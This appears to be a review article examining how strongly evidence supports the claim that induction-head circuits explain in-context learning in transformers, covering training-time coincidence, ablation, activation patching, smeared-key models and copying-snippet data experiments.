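# Circumstantial and direct causal evidence that a circuit explains a capability of a neural network

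## What it means to say that one circuit explains a capability

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that aims to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. It usually explains them in terms of circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often claim that one circuit produces one of a network's capabilities, such as recalling a fact or continuing a pattern. This is a causal claim, and the evidence for it varies widely in strength. Circumstantial evidence is an observation that the claim predicts but that rival explanations predict too. Direct causal evidence comes from changing the circuit itself, in the model the claim is about, and measuring the effect on the capability.

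A much-discussed example is in-context learning, a language model's use of earlier text in its input to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a small mechanism, the induction circuit, produces most of the in-context learning in large models. They described their argument as circumstantial, named several ways it could be wrong, and published it partly so that others could build on it.

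### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

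The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the input. The vector passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the sum.

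Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head places on the key's position, and the more information it copies from there to the current position. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately, and they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with small attention-only models because they had made much less progress in understanding MLP layers.

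### The induction circuit

Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and, a few sentences later, "Mrs" again. Real models split "Dursley" into several tokens, but this example treats it as one to make the mechanism easier to follow. Two attention heads in different layers then predict "Dursley" as follows.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position just before it. At "Dursley", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
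2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the residual stream. The key at "Dursley" now carries "Mrs", the token one place back.
3. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches keys that carry "Mrs". Its attention therefore lands on "Dursley".
4. The induction head copies what it finds there. This raises the logit of "Dursley", the raw score that the model converts into a probability for the next token.

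The general rule, [A][B] … [A] → [B], works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because a head scores a position using only the vectors at that position and the current one, and in a one-layer model the vector at [B] holds no information about the [A] before it. The rule also has a characteristic failure. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that, after the "Mrs" in that first "Mrs Potter", models with induction heads wrongly favour the first token of "Dursley".

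In large models the researchers could not trace these steps through the weights, so they defined an induction head by what it does. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, ordinary regularities of language cannot help the model predict the repeat. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure prefix matching in the same way, using 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it places on rᵢ₊₁ when it processes the second copy of rᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

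The definition covers only the copying of repeated sequences. Heads could satisfy it without driving in-context learning on ordinary text, so the 2022 hypothesis is not true by definition.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes as text accumulates. Yin and Steinhardt call the measure the token-loss difference:

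token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

L(n) is the average loss at the nth token of a passage. Olsson and colleagues wrote the subtraction in both orders in the same paper, so this report uses L(50) − L(500), where a higher number means more in-context learning. Most of their models finished training with a score of about 0.4 nats. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, such a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, using geometric averages.

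This measure leaves out whatever a model gains from the first 50 tokens, which is a lot. The largest model in the 2022 study, with 13 billion parameters, had about the same token-loss difference as a two-layer model. The larger model predicted better at every position, but most of its advantage arose within the first ten tokens.

The other common measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. The examples might pair English words with their French translations, and the model then has to translate a new word. Yin and Steinhardt used 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

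A model can do well on one measure of in-context learning and poorly on another. For example, a model that only repeats names and stock phrases will have a lower loss late in a long document, but it may be unable to work out from ten word pairs that the task is translation. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. The difference in loss between early and late tokens showed a different pattern. The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning is therefore testable only once it specifies which measure it refers to.

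### The 2022 hypothesis and its six parts

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads may account for more than half of the in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying could hardly account for that much, so the hypothesis includes a looser kind of matching. It holds that most of this learning comes from circuits that work in the same way as the two-head circuit, or a similar way, but complete [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. A French word and its English equivalent would be similar enough to match.

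The researchers then divided the claim by strength and by type of model. Induction heads might contribute some or the majority of a model's in-context learning. The models were small and attention-only (one to six layers), small with MLP layers (also one to six), or large (4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters). The researchers graded their evidence across 34 models for each of the six combinations, using the grade of their strongest argument.

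| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The upper row is easier to defend, because a head that completes repeated names must help with at least those tokens. The main hypothesis is in the bottom right-hand cell, the only one of the six whose evidence is purely correlational. The researchers had ablations for the small models, in which they removed a head's output from a trained model and measured the effect, but they had none for the large models.

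### What correlation leaves open

A correlation between a circuit and a capability fits at least three causal pictures.

```
Circuit causes capability:
    circuit ──────────> capability

Shared cause:
    shared cause ─────> circuit
    shared cause ─────> capability

One of several causes:
    circuit ──────────> capability
    other mechanisms ─> capability
```

Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, which is consistent with all three pictures. They also suggested a plausible shared cause. At some point in training, a model may learn to chain heads in different layers through the residual stream. Induction heads need this, and other mechanisms that use earlier text might too. The heads and the capability would then appear together even if the heads contributed little to it.

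Removing the circuit helps distinguish these three possibilities. In an imaginary model with a token-loss difference of 0.40 nats, removing the induction circuit should reduce the difference to about zero if the circuit is the only cause. The difference should stay at 0.40 if the circuit and the capability are linked only by a shared cause, and it should fall part of the way, say to 0.25, if the circuit is one of several causes.

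The alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling combines these pictures. Learning to chain heads might produce induction heads and many other chained heads at once. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so above a certain size the others might together contribute more than the induction heads. Induction heads would then contribute some of the capability but not the majority, and everything the researchers saw in training would look the same. The "medium" grade in the bottom right-hand cell therefore seems too high.

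### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the ladder of causation. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey, illustrates the upper two with aspirin: *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts asking whether a headache will go away if I take one with asking whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Applied to induction heads, the levels look like this:

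- **Association**, p(y | x): do models with stronger induction heads have a larger token-loss difference?
- **Intervention**, p(y | do(x)): if researchers remove the induction heads, how does the token-loss difference change on average? The "do" marks a value that someone set, as opposed to one that someone merely observed.
- **Counterfactual**, p(yₓ′ | x, y): on this passage, where the model did predict "Dursley", would it have done so without the head?

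Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, researchers intervene on some component and then write about "the" circuit. The count needs some caution because Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged the strength of a claim largely from its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and they acknowledge that these may be just the field's habits of speech.

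Philosophers dispute how sharp the border is between intervention and counterfactual. Tim Maudlin objected that the definition of an intervention involves counterfactual reasoning, and *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) gives a logical analysis that lends some support to doubts about where Pearl drew the line. The difficulty is milder for neural networks than for headaches, because a researcher can run the same passage with and without an attention head, while a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same headache. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. Letting later heads shift their attention in response to the removal can give a different answer from freezing their attention at its original values.

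Even a clear effect from an intervention does not establish the mechanism. Neuroscientists have met the same problem. If a brain circuit controls aggression, then manipulating it will alter aggressive behaviour. But altered behaviour does not prove that the circuit controls aggression, because damage to many parts of a brain, or of a network, will change what it does. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* identifies inferring control from altered behaviour as the fallacy of the converse.

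Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a measured effect supports a causal explanation only under assumptions, which researchers should state. They list three for activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run: the chosen components cover all the causal routes to the behaviour, the replacement does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric reflects the property of interest. The third assumption matters a good deal for in-context learning because it has two measures.

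None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A follow-up on 30 papers found none either, but that result adds little because its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not reveal a section in the body of a paper.

### Necessary, sufficient and "most"

"The circuit explains the capability" can mean that the circuit is necessary for the capability, is sufficient for it, or accounts for most of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard definitions of "necessary" and "sufficient". A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, which researchers usually test by ablation. A component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

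Researchers usually test sufficiency with activation patching, which checks something weaker than the definition because the rest of the network is still running. They might run a model on a passage that has "Mrs Potter" where the original had "Mrs Dursley", insert one component's value from the original run, and see whether the model predicts "Dursley" again. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore describes a component that passes this test as sufficient to restore the behaviour. If patching corrupted values into a good run breaks the behaviour, the component is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other.

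In two toy circuits, components A and B feed an output. The output needs both A and B in the AND circuit, but either is enough in the OR circuit.

| Experiment | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A, leave B intact | Output fails | Output survives |
| Restore A, leave B corrupted | Output still fails | Output returns |
| Verdict on A | Necessary, not sufficient | Sufficient, not necessary |

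Real networks contain both arrangements. The previous-token head and the induction head form something like an AND, because the circuit needs both. A backup head, which takes over when researchers disable another head, forms something like an OR with that head. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), such redundancy is very common in neural networks, and tests that remove one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. A head can be fully responsible for an effect in normal operation and still look dispensable in these tests. Similarly, several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories, but *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that it can be sufficient.

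Sufficiency also does not show that a circuit is unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph that gives the same output as the network on a chosen set of inputs. Many graphs meet that condition for the same network. Adding a variable that doesn't affect the output produces another such graph, as does expressing an internal variable in different coordinates. One could accept only the smallest circuit, but finding it is computationally intractable in general.

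"Accounts for most" is a claim about quantity, and it is the one that the 2022 hypothesis makes. A natural way to define a circuit's share uses the token-loss difference D before and after removal:

share = (D intact − D without the circuit) / D intact

If removing the circuit lowers D from 0.40 to 0.10 nats, the circuit's share of in-context learning is 75 per cent. The circuit is not strictly necessary for in-context learning, because a quarter of it remains after the removal. Nor does the result show that the circuit is sufficient for the other three quarters, which may also depend on other parts of the network. A component can also be necessary for a capability without explaining it. Deleting the table that turns tokens into vectors would eliminate in-context learning, but nobody would call that table its mechanism.

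Another problem with the formula is that its shares can be treated as parts of a whole only when the components' contributions are additive. In the toy AND circuit, removing either A or B eliminates the capability, so each has a share of 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent. In the toy OR circuit, removing either one alone has no effect, so each has a share of zero, although together they produce the entire capability.

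In attention-only models, the logits are a sum of one term for each head and one term that depends only on the current token, apart from a final rescaling. The current-token term cannot use earlier text, so all in-context learning must originate in the heads, and ablation is a principled way to divide it among them, at least if the researcher holds attention patterns fixed. In models with MLP layers, the heads' contributions no longer separate this way, because an MLP's output can depend on several heads jointly. Olsson and colleagues had ablations for small models of both kinds, but for this reason they graded the evidence for the majority claim "strong" in attention-only models and only "medium" in those with MLPs.

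## Timing: the circuit and the capability appear together in training

A finished model contains both induction heads and the capacity for in-context learning, but its weights don't show which developed first. Olsson and colleagues therefore began by saving copies of each model during training, called snapshots or checkpoints, and measuring the attention heads and the token-loss difference in each copy. Ablating a head in the finished model cannot replace these measurements. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, ablation shows only that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, not that its formation caused the capability to develop.

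### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed one training run for each of 34 models. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there for the rest of training. They put the rise at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. In terms of probability, the models predicted the 500th token better than the 50th by a factor of at most 1.16 before the rise and about 1.5 after it.

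Induction heads formed in the same window. The prefix-matching scores of a few heads jumped from low values while the token-loss difference was rising. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. The loss averages over so many tokens that the emergence of an ability such as arithmetic would hardly show in it, so a visible bump means that predictions changed on a lot of ordinary text.

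A fourth measurement tracked the models' predictions in more detail. The researchers recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage, and reduced these losses to the two dimensions along which the snapshots varied most. When plotted in these two dimensions, the models' paths through training turned sharply in the same window.

One-layer models were the exception throughout. They formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning, and their loss curves had no bump.

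The researchers chose the boundaries of the window by looking at how fast the token-loss difference was changing, so the improvement in in-context learning inside the window was expected. They discovered that the heads, the loss and the path changed there too. The jump doesn't seem to depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens, which was fairly arbitrary. Before the window, a model's loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a passage. After the window, it kept improving well past that point.

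Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions had changed in the Harry Potter passage described earlier. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The last piece of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage, became much easier to predict, while the first "Mrs Potter" became harder. The second change is stronger evidence because a copying rule would make that particular prediction worse, while a general improvement in the use of context would not be expected to make a prediction worse. This connects the heads to some of the change, though the evidence is one passage that the researchers treated as an anecdote.

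### Checks on the schedule and the data

A circuit and a capability can appear together because something else in training changed at the same moment. For example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, usually rises gradually at the start of training (the warm-up). Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, may also change partway through. Olsson and colleagues reported that the phase change did not appear to correspond to any scheduled change of this kind.

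The technical details complicate this account. In the small models, the phase change happened at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the general window. The warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it ended during the phase change. The cut in weight decay came after the phase change, at about 5 billion tokens. One-layer models went through the same warm-up without a phase change, so the warm-up alone cannot produce one, but it could still have affected when the phase change happened.

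The second check was to train some of the small models on a different dataset. The original was mostly filtered web text and books, with about 10 per cent Python code, and the replacement was internet books only. The phase change developed in the same way, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one dataset.

However, Olsson and colleagues trained all models that shared a dataset on the same text in the same order, so an unusual batch of text could have set off the phase change in all of them at the same step. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide later evidence against this possibility in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They used influence functions on small models from the public Pythia family to estimate how the strength of an induction head would change if one training sample had counted for slightly more.

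The most influential samples tended to be highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files, and they were spread evenly over training, with no influx when the heads formed. Chen and colleagues then took the influential samples from a 100-step stretch of the transition and replaced them with influential samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements also promoted the heads, and did so better than random samples. Head scores kept rising even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that stretch. A special batch therefore probably didn't trigger the heads' formation, at least in Pythia models. The shared data order still matters because it makes the models less independent of one another.

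### How much fifteen snapshots can show

Olsson and colleagues listed low time resolution as the first weakness of their argument for large models. They had 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model, about one for every 50 million tokens, but only 15 of each large model (14 of the largest), taken each time the number of training steps doubled. The snapshot at step 2,048 came after 2.15 billion tokens. The next two came after about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, except for the two largest models, whose batch size increased after step 2,048.

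Only one of these snapshots lies between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In a large model, "at the same time" can therefore only mean "between the same two snapshots", which may be two billion tokens apart. The plotted curves might look the same whether the heads formed a billion tokens before the capability improved or a billion tokens after.

A calculation illustrates how much a coincidence at this resolution is worth. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of the real odds. Fifteen snapshots mark off 14 intervals. Suppose that the jump in head scores and the jump in in-context learning have nothing to do with each other, and that each is equally likely to fall in any interval. Then

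P(same interval) = 1/14 ≈ 7%

For a single model, that is weak evidence against chance. There were six large models, and if they were six independent tests, the probability that the two jumps coincide in all of them would be

(1/14)⁶ = 1/7,529,536

or about one in 7.5 million.

The second figure depends on assumptions that do not hold. Abrupt changes are more likely in some parts of training than in others. If only four of the 14 intervals were plausible places for a jump, the chance of a coincidence would be one in four for each model and about one in 4,000 for all six. A more serious problem is that the six models had similar architectures and schedules, and saw the same data in the same order. If the shared schedule fixes the interval for each kind of jump, all six models must agree, so the six coincidences count as one and the probability returns to 7 per cent. The models are presumably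 somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent, but single runs on one schedule do not show where.

### Why the heads formed at the same time in every model

Later work on when induction heads form gives some idea of how independent the models were. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied two settings. One was the batch size B, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its weights. The other was the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They marked the start of head formation as the first bend in the curve of the best prefix-matching score, and fitted an equation to 35 models:

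U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the heads begin to form. Since each update uses B × C tokens, the number of tokens before that point is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

When the batch size doubles, the heads appear after about 23 per cent fewer updates but about 55 per cent more tokens.

The equation has no term for model size. Aoyama and colleagues tried adding one, but it made no significant difference (p = 0.97), even though their models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, which slightly overstates the equation's accuracy because B × C enters both counts and would produce some correlation by itself. In a stricter test, the equation predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fitting and accounted for between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. When the researchers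 repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds, the results were close to the originals.

All the models in the 2022 study had a context length of 8,192 tokens, and early in training they all used about one million tokens per update, which implies batches of about 128 sequences. They therefore had the same batch size B and context length C. If model size makes no difference, their heads should all have formed at about the same point, and they did. The agreement between a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model is largely a consequence of these shared settings, so the models together are closer to one observation about timing than to dozens.

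The check on the second dataset is somewhat weakened in the same way. Aoyama and colleagues varied how much of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition produced stronger heads and a steeper rise, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. If the batch size and context length stay the same, the rise might therefore be expected to begin at about the same time on a different dataset, however the heads relate to in-context learning.

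For the 2022 models, the equation predicts a phase change at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed one. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with much shorter contexts, and suggest that the equation may hold only until long contexts make the earlier copy of a token harder to find. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this some theoretical support. It analyses a minimal task in which the model must retrieve a label from a list of item–label pairs, and finds that the time to learn the task eventually grows with the square of the number of pairs.

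The long warm-up in 2022 may also have delayed the heads, but it is unlikely to have triggered them. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the warm-up always ended after about 10 million tokens, while according to the equation the heads start to form anywhere from 16 million tokens (16 sequences of 64 tokens per update) to about 400 million (512 sequences of 1,024).

A better test of the coincidence would compare runs that differ in the settings that control timing, or at least in their random seeds. Varying the seeds is not hard for small models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which concerns other aspects of behaviour, used six runs of each of three architectures, each run with different seeds for the initial weights and the handling of the data. For induction heads, the test would be whether the token-loss difference rises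 earlier in the runs where the heads form earlier.

Aoyama and colleagues moved the heads in this way, but they tracked associative recall, which is how well the whole model predicts B after A B … A in repeated random text. Induction heads are defined by nearly the same task, so it is reassuring about the measurements that recall improves along with the heads, but this is little evidence about in-context learning on ordinary text.

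### Which came first

Timing is most useful as evidence against a hypothesis. If in-context learning had reached 0.4 nats while every prefix-matching score was still near zero, induction heads could not have caused the rise. The hypothesis passed this test in all the small models, where snapshots are frequent enough to have revealed a failure.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the sequence in more detail in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. It divides training into stages using a measure of how many ways the weights can vary slightly without changing the loss. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed next and induction heads formed after them, which is the order the two-head circuit requires. The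 token-loss difference improved as the induction heads developed. Training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages.

When a circuit and a capability appear at slightly different times in training, their order can depend on how each is measured. In the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, the accuracy of associative recall rose slightly later than the head scores, as one would expect if the heads were its cause. But accuracy improves only when the correct token becomes the model's top choice, so it does not change if that token climbs from last place among 50,257 to second. When the researchers instead measured the correct token's average rank, it improved at about the same time as the head scores, so at least part of the delay came from the choice of measure.

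A definition can also guarantee that the circuit and the capability appear together. In the theoretical work on item–label pairs, in-context learning counts as having emerged as soon as the induction head is present. That convention is reasonable for deriving how long learning takes, but results that rely on it can't test whether the two coincide.

### Why timing cannot divide up the capability

Olsson and colleagues argued that two sharp transitions would hardly coincide across so many models by pure chance. This is convincing even after a generous discount for shared settings, given how closely the curves match in the small models. But chance was never the most serious rival. The serious one is a shared cause, such as the model learning to chain heads in different layers. One can compare the two explanations by asking how strongly each predicts what the researchers saw:

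P(coincidence | heads cause the capability) / P(coincidence | shared cause)

If learning to chain heads produces the induction heads and the other mechanisms together, the coincidence in timing is almost certain under either explanation. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and finding the same pattern in more models does not help.

The one-layer exception has the same limitation. A one-layer model cannot form induction heads or any other mechanism that chains heads across layers, so both explanations predict that it will not go through the phase change. The breadth of the phase change may slightly favour a shared cause. The bump in the loss and the turn in the path suggest that a lot changed in these models at once, as one would expect if several mechanisms had become available together.

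Changing the training data does not settle whether the circuit causes the capability. When Chen and colleagues deleted the samples that most encouraged induction heads, the heads formed later and in-context learning suffered. When they duplicated those samples, both improved sooner. These results are direct evidence about the effects of the data, though Chen and colleagues call them direct causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning. The samples were mostly repetitive text, which could equally train any other mechanism that exploits repetition, and the researchers concede that hidden confounders remain possible. A better way to separate the explanations is to intervene more selectively on the circuit's formation, as Olsson and colleagues tried to do by building part of the circuit into the architecture.

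The jump in token-loss difference combines the effects of everything that changed during the phase change, so its size does not show how much induction heads contributed. More than 75 per cent of the final difference appeared in that period, and Olsson and colleagues remark that one might "naively" take this as the amount that induction heads are responsible for. Suppose that the jump was 0.30 nats in some model. The curves would be identical whether induction heads contributed all of it or contributed 0.10 while other newly formed heads contributed 0.20.

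Olsson and colleagues graded the timing argument "medium" both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute the majority. The first grade seems fair, but the timing is no better evidence for a share of 80 per cent than for a share of 30 per cent.

The token-loss difference stays at 0.4 nats long after the phase change, but the mechanisms behind it may change. The difference is relative to the loss at the 50th token, which keeps falling as the model trains. A hypothetical model might have losses of 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th just after the phase change, and 3.0 and 2.6 at the end of training. The difference is 0.4 both times, but the later 0.4 is probably harder to achieve, because the model now predicts the easy tokens well without much context. Some of it may therefore come from mechanisms that did not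 exist earlier, such as function vector heads, which develop later in training than induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues could not explain why the two trends should balance so exactly in models of such different sizes. They sensibly concluded that their argument is stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training, although the hypothesis is about fully trained models.

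## Making the circuit easier to form

To get evidence beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues altered how attention heads compute their keys, which changed when induction heads could form. In-context learning changed too. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, later tried to promote the same heads by changing the training text, but few-shot accuracy did not reliably improve.

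### Keys that include the previous token

A normal induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to put "Mrs" into the key at "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues reasoned that the second layer matters only because it gets the previous token into the key. Their "smeared key" models do that directly:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁, where s = σ(α)

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j and kⱼ₋₁ is the key one position earlier. The sigmoid function σ turns any number α into a number between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, trained along with its other weights. The first token of a passage keeps its ordinary key because no token comes before it.

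Suppose that a head's query at the second "Mrs" scores 10 against the ordinary key of "Mrs" and 0 against the key of any other token. With s = 1, the keys are unchanged, and the head attends to the earlier "Mrs". With s = 0.1, the key at "Dursley" is nine tenths the key of "Mrs", so "Dursley" scores 9 and the earlier "Mrs" scores 1. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the head now attends about 3,000 times as much to "Dursley" as to "Mrs". The change affects where a head attends but not what it copies from there, so the head copies "Dursley" and completes the pattern in a single layer.

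The modification is tiny. The small models had 12 heads per layer, so a one-layer model gains 12 trainable numbers.

Olsson and colleagues made different predictions for different versions of their hypothesis. If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If the heads are only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

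The results fitted the first version. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The rise in the token-loss difference shifted along with the formation of the induction heads.

### What this adds to the timing evidence

Each smeared-key model had as its control an ordinary model of the same size, trained in the same way. Because both models had the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and data order, none of these can explain why one changed before the other. The ordinary models alone could not provide this comparison, because shared settings largely determined when the heads formed in all of them.

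The one-layer result also counts against the shared cause that most worried Olsson and colleagues, learning to chain heads across layers. A one-layer model cannot do this, yet its in-context learning still rose sharply once its keys included the previous token. The rise therefore doesn't require chaining, although chaining is the usual way to get that token into the key. This is progress, because the timing data fitted both explanations equally well.

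However, Olsson and colleagues trained only two smeared-key models, one with one layer and one with two. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the one-layer result, because it is a difference in kind. More random seeds would have strengthened the evidence for the two-layer result, which is a difference in timing.

### What it leaves open

Every head can use smeared keys, for induction or for other mechanisms. In the Harry Potter passage, for example, a head at the word "he" could attend to whatever follows "Mr" and recover the name "Dursley". This would make later text easier to predict and needs the same information in the key as induction, but it isn't induction because "he" doesn't repeat "Mr". The experiment shows that access to the previous token matters, but induction is only the best-known of several possible uses for that access.

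*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial check using a related design, in which each head mixes both its keys and the content it copies with those of the previous token. On random sequences with repeated tokens, one layer of this kind learned induction perfectly and much faster than two ordinary layers did. The change neither helped nor hurt when a model had to use preceding tokens differently, by memorising which token follows each of about 200 fixed pairs.

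So shifting keys does not improve everything that involves nearby tokens. But Xu and colleagues point out that one ordinary attention layer can already do tasks of this type, so there was little for the change to improve. The test does not cover the more worrying rival mechanisms, like the one in the "he" example, which ordinary one-layer models cannot form.

In the two-layer model, an earlier rise could also come partly from other mechanisms that use the capacity freed by smeared keys. Without smeared keys, the first layer has to supply the previous-token head, and the vector at each position needs room to store the identity of the previous token as well as the current one.

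Even if induction produces all the in-context learning in these models, it may not produce most of it in large ones. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, meaning roughly the simplest mechanism that produces it. A one-layer model has 12 heads and few alternatives to induction. Their largest model had 1,600 heads, and its other mechanisms could contribute more than induction does.

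The main mechanism might also change during training. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) raises the possibility that induction heads are a scaffold for more complex computations that use the context. If so, making the heads form sooner would make the capability appear sooner, even if other components were mainly responsible for it by the end of training.

Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones. Even "weak" seems generous, since they trained no large model with smeared keys. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the experiment as causal evidence that the circuit's formation produced the capability, and presents smeared keys as a forerunner of methods that control when and whether a mechanism forms. The causal interpretation is reasonable for one- and two-layer models, though the researchers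 intervened on all keys, not just the induction circuit. The survey also refers to "deeper models" without mentioning that these had two layers, and it omits Olsson and colleagues' caution about large models.

### Copying practice in the training text

Sabry and Belz changed the training data and kept the architecture the same. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds short snippets to ordinary training text. Each snippet is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Predicting the second half requires copying from the first, which is the task that defines an induction head.

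Sabry and Belz trained four versions of each model:

- **Natural text only**, as the baseline.
- **Forward copying**, with the snippets just described.
- **Backward copying**, where the second half repeats the tokens in reverse order.
- **Mixed**, where a coin flip decides the direction of each snippet.

The chance of inserting a snippet before a passage of natural text fell steadily from 50 per cent at the start of training to zero at the end. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the results are averages over three random seeds. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

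Sabry and Belz measured induction activity in the finished models with what is essentially each head's prefix-matching score, using runs of 500 random tokens. In the two smaller sizes, snippets moved the strongest induction heads to earlier layers, by about three layers at 0.13 billion parameters and two at 0.5 billion. Snippets also slightly increased the number of induction heads. Counting only the best head in each layer, 3 heads had a positive score in the smallest natural-text model and 5 in the mixed version. At 0.5 billion parameters, the counts were 7 and 8.

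At 1 billion parameters, the effect reversed. The natural-text model had 12 such heads and the forward-copying model had 6. The natural-text model's induction heads also appeared in earlier layers, and its early peaks were higher than in any Bi-Induct version. Sabry and Belz say their method reliably increases induction-head activity, but this was not true of their largest models.

They then tested few-shot accuracy on two sets of tasks. The first was 14 standard benchmarks, such as science questions and commonsense reasoning, with three worked examples per prompt. The second was 19 simple function-style probes with ten examples each, in which the model had to infer a rule such as "capitalise the word" or "choose the first of three items". They also measured perplexity on held-out natural text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

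| Test | Parameters | Natural text | Forward | Backward | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (%) | 0.13B | 22.7 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| | 0.5B | 23.6 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| | 1B | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Function probes (%) | 0.13B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
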